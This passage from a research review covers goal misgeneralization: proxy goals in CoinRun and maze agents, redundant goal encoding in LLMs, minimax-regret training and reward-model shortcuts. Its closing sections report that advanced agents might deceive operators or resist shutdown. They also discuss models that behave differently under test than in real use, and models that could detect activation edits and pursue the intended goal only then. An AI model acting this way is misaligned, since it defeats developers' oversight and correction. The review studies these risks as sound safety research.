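The other results are less encouraging for a developer who wants to remove the proxy. Subtracting the corner direction did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways. A perturbation that misses these would leave the later layers with conflicting information about where the cheese is.

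Goals in language models show similar redundancy. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as it worked through lists of small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. The researchers found 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text, whose combined output represented the next task. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The model still did its tasks well when they blocked these heads from taking in information from the text, and its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250 heads.

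Sen Sharma and colleagues also changed what the 250 heads read from the task description, and the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They conclude that the model frequently works out its current goal again from the prompt, rather than simply carrying forward one it has already formed. If so, perturbing the goal at one point in the text may have little lasting effect. However, these goals were written in the prompt, and a goal that training has built into the weights could behave differently.

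A model can also encode the right goal and still respond to something that merely resembles one. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text grids. Probes could recover the goal's approximate location from the model's activations. When the grid also contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Although 97.2% of all moves were optimal, 75% of the rest went towards the key. The instructions explained that keys open doors, so the prompt may be as much a cause of this behaviour as training.

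### Whether a perturbation pulls the goal and its proxy apart

A goal is easiest to separate from its proxy when the agent's concepts are explicit. Delfosse and colleagues built agents that receive the positions of named objects and choose moves with a readable decision tree. In Pong, the tree showed that an agent was placing its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both this agent and standard neural networks fell to about the level of random play.

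After the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, the agents could play both versions of the game. This is concept ablation applied to a proxy goal, and it worked with the original reward. But the conditions were favourable, because the object positions came from the game's memory, with the ball and opponent already separated. A person also had to notice the problem, and the usual heat maps for the standard networks would not have helped much because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

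Learned features don't separate so neatly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

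Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the opposite in a maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature becomes the goal evidently depends on details of the images and the network. Brown and Young also found that training an agent to seek one feature could change how much it valued another. Perturbing a single feature might have similar side effects.

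Brown and Young's two-stage results are more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct a goal late in training. Agents still valued the first object's features after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned much less about the new feature. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that has already learned to go right might learn little about the coin from further levels in which going right still works. This resembles entrenchment, although Brown and Young changed the objects in the maze and did not perturb the agents' representations.

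### Whether the reward follows the intended goal

If two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, an agent earns the same reward in training for pursuing either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when the intended goal and another goal have the same optimal policies throughout training, training may produce an agent that is capable everywhere but pursues the other goal. The proof doesn't show that this is likely.

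Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse what training does when several ways of behaving are already available. They describe a model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i = e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$. If policy $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ and the whole mixture earns $\bar R$, gradient ascent changes the weights according to

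$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

A policy that already has a large weight therefore grows faster than an equally successful one with a small weight. Suppose a CoinRun agent starts with a 20% chance of heading for the coin, a 30% chance of going right, and a 50% chance of moving aimlessly. With the coin at the right-hand end, the first two policies earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing. When the average reward reaches 0.99, the agent goes right 82% of the time and heads for the coin 17% of the time. Training turned a small initial preference for going right into a large one, even though both policies earned the same reward.

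Experiments in the same paper show how completely training can select one policy. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on an equal mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions marked A and refused the same questions marked B, while "Bob" did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A alone, accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero because the model now almost always behaved as Alice. It could still answer the questions, since it answered the same ones when they were marked A.

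The letter in front of the question is a spurious feature here, so randomizing the model's representation of it while holding the answers fixed would be the right kind of perturbation. But if half the A questions looked like B questions, Alice and Bob would earn the same reward. The reward would then not shift the idealized mixture toward either of them, and the model would have to learn a new policy of answering both.

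Training on the missing situations one at a time may not be enough. In another experiment, the researchers built a model whose policies depended on the year attached to a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed the underperformance for 2026 but not for 2027.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an approach that needs less reward information. Its agent first trained with the coin on the right, then continued to learn in the test levels without any reward information from them. It still generalized to the intended goal. An agent can apparently learn something useful from seeing levels where the coin is not at the end, even if nobody tells it whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level.

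### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for training situations in which a proxy goal fails. Their measure is *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return that the agent's policy $\pi$ achieves there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training looks instead for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

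$$\min_\pi \max_\theta\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the correct answer isn't fixed. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour in the level the search has chosen, so the correct behaviour changes when the cheese moves.

Minimax regret training has the greatest advantage over ordinary training when informative levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can produce this agent. But the agent's regret in one of the rare levels may be close to 1, and minimax regret training minimizes the largest regret, however rare the level where it occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$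 of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels.

Real training only approximates this. The simpler of the two methods tested draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent further on those with the highest estimates. The more advanced method also makes random edits to those levels. The tests used three grid-world tasks: finding cheese that is usually in a corner, finding cheese that is usually on a dish, and collecting keys to open chests. In the last task, an agent trained with many chests and few keys may learn to hoard keys.

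With a fixed mix of levels, agents in the corner and key tasks pursued the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish task, 1% was enough. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that pursued the intended goal at 1%, and some needed even fewer distinguishing levels. The editing method with exact regret values succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000.

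Calculating exact regret requires a program that can solve every level, which isn't available for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with the best return it has achieved in the level. In the key task, agents seldom happened to get a high return when there were few chests, so the estimated regret was too low in the most informative levels. With these estimates, the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

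Both methods also failed when none of the levels they drew separated the goals. The editing method could overcome this only if someone designed edits that can create levels that separate them. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in every level the search might choose, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have specified it badly in those unusual cases.

A search inside the agent's representation could borrow this idea and look for the coin position with the highest regret, but it would still need a way to calculate the best possible return for a coin that isn't really there. In a maze, the channels that Mini and colleagues found map onto locations, so a trainer could reward the agent for reaching the edited location. Mini and colleagues edited the channels only while running the trained network and did not train it on the edits.

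### When the reward is itself a learned model

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward, so they train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model trained on it has a badly specified reward and can behave badly even if it optimizes that reward perfectly.

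*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) studies a shortcut that arises because the people who judge answers often write the prompts too. In the paper's example, some people care about helpfulness and ask for assistance, while others care about harmlessness and try to provoke bad behaviour. The type of prompt then correlates with the standard of judgement, and the reward model may fail to separate the two.

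They trained three reward models that were told which standard each person applied. The basic model received the standard as an extra input. Another computed one representation of the text and used a separate output for each standard. The third added adversarial removal, which made the representation less useful for predicting the person's standard and was meant to remove information about the prompt type as well. The table shows accuracy on prompts of one type judged by the other standard, where guessing would give 50%.

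| Training examples in which prompt type matched standard | Basic | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Removal helped most when the correlation was strong but imperfect. When it was perfect, removal didn't help with these cases, and the basic model did slightly better. If the data contain no harmful requests judged for helpfulness, they don't show what the right judgement would be. Waterbirds without counterexamples lacks the same kind of information, which Roder and Schweighofer supplied with an annotator's marks.

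Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because with a perfect correlation, the model with removal scored 68.4% on matching prompts, tied for the highest result in the study. The experiment was also easier for all three models than real use would be, since real users rarely state which standard they are applying. The judgements for mismatched prompts were synthetic, so they may be more regular than those of real people.

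### From small agents to more capable systems

In the game experiments, goal misgeneralization led to missed coins and wasted keys. Langosco and colleagues argue that it could be far more dangerous in advanced systems, because an agent that keeps its capabilities can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, including by deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. Their experiments support the claim that skills and goals can generalize differently, but did not measure whether the harm grows with capability.

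Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about their method because a more capable system should also be better at finding situations where an agent has high regret, so the method might improve along with the agents. Their results partly fit this, since the more advanced methods were generally more robust. But the key task showed that a more flexible search can do more damage when its estimates are biased. A stronger search would also be better at finding situations where the reward is wrong.

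The language-model evidence is closer to current systems but more artificial. Barzdukas and colleagues built the conditional policies into their models and repeated the main result in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They connect this result to findings that frontier models can often tell a test from real use. If a model already behaved differently in the two cases, training on test-like tasks could strengthen its policy for tests and leave its policy for real use unchanged. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can have this effect on a model with such policies, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates them.

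Training on perturbed representations might face the same difficulty. Edits often produce combinations of activations that no real input would, so a capable model could learn to recognize them and pursue the intended goal only when it detects an edit. The behaviour of some models trained with inoculation prompts similarly came to depend on a cue. None of the agents in these studies trained under perturbed goal representations, so this remains a conjecture. Testing it would require comparing an agent's choices under edited activations with its choices when the real coin or cheese has moved.
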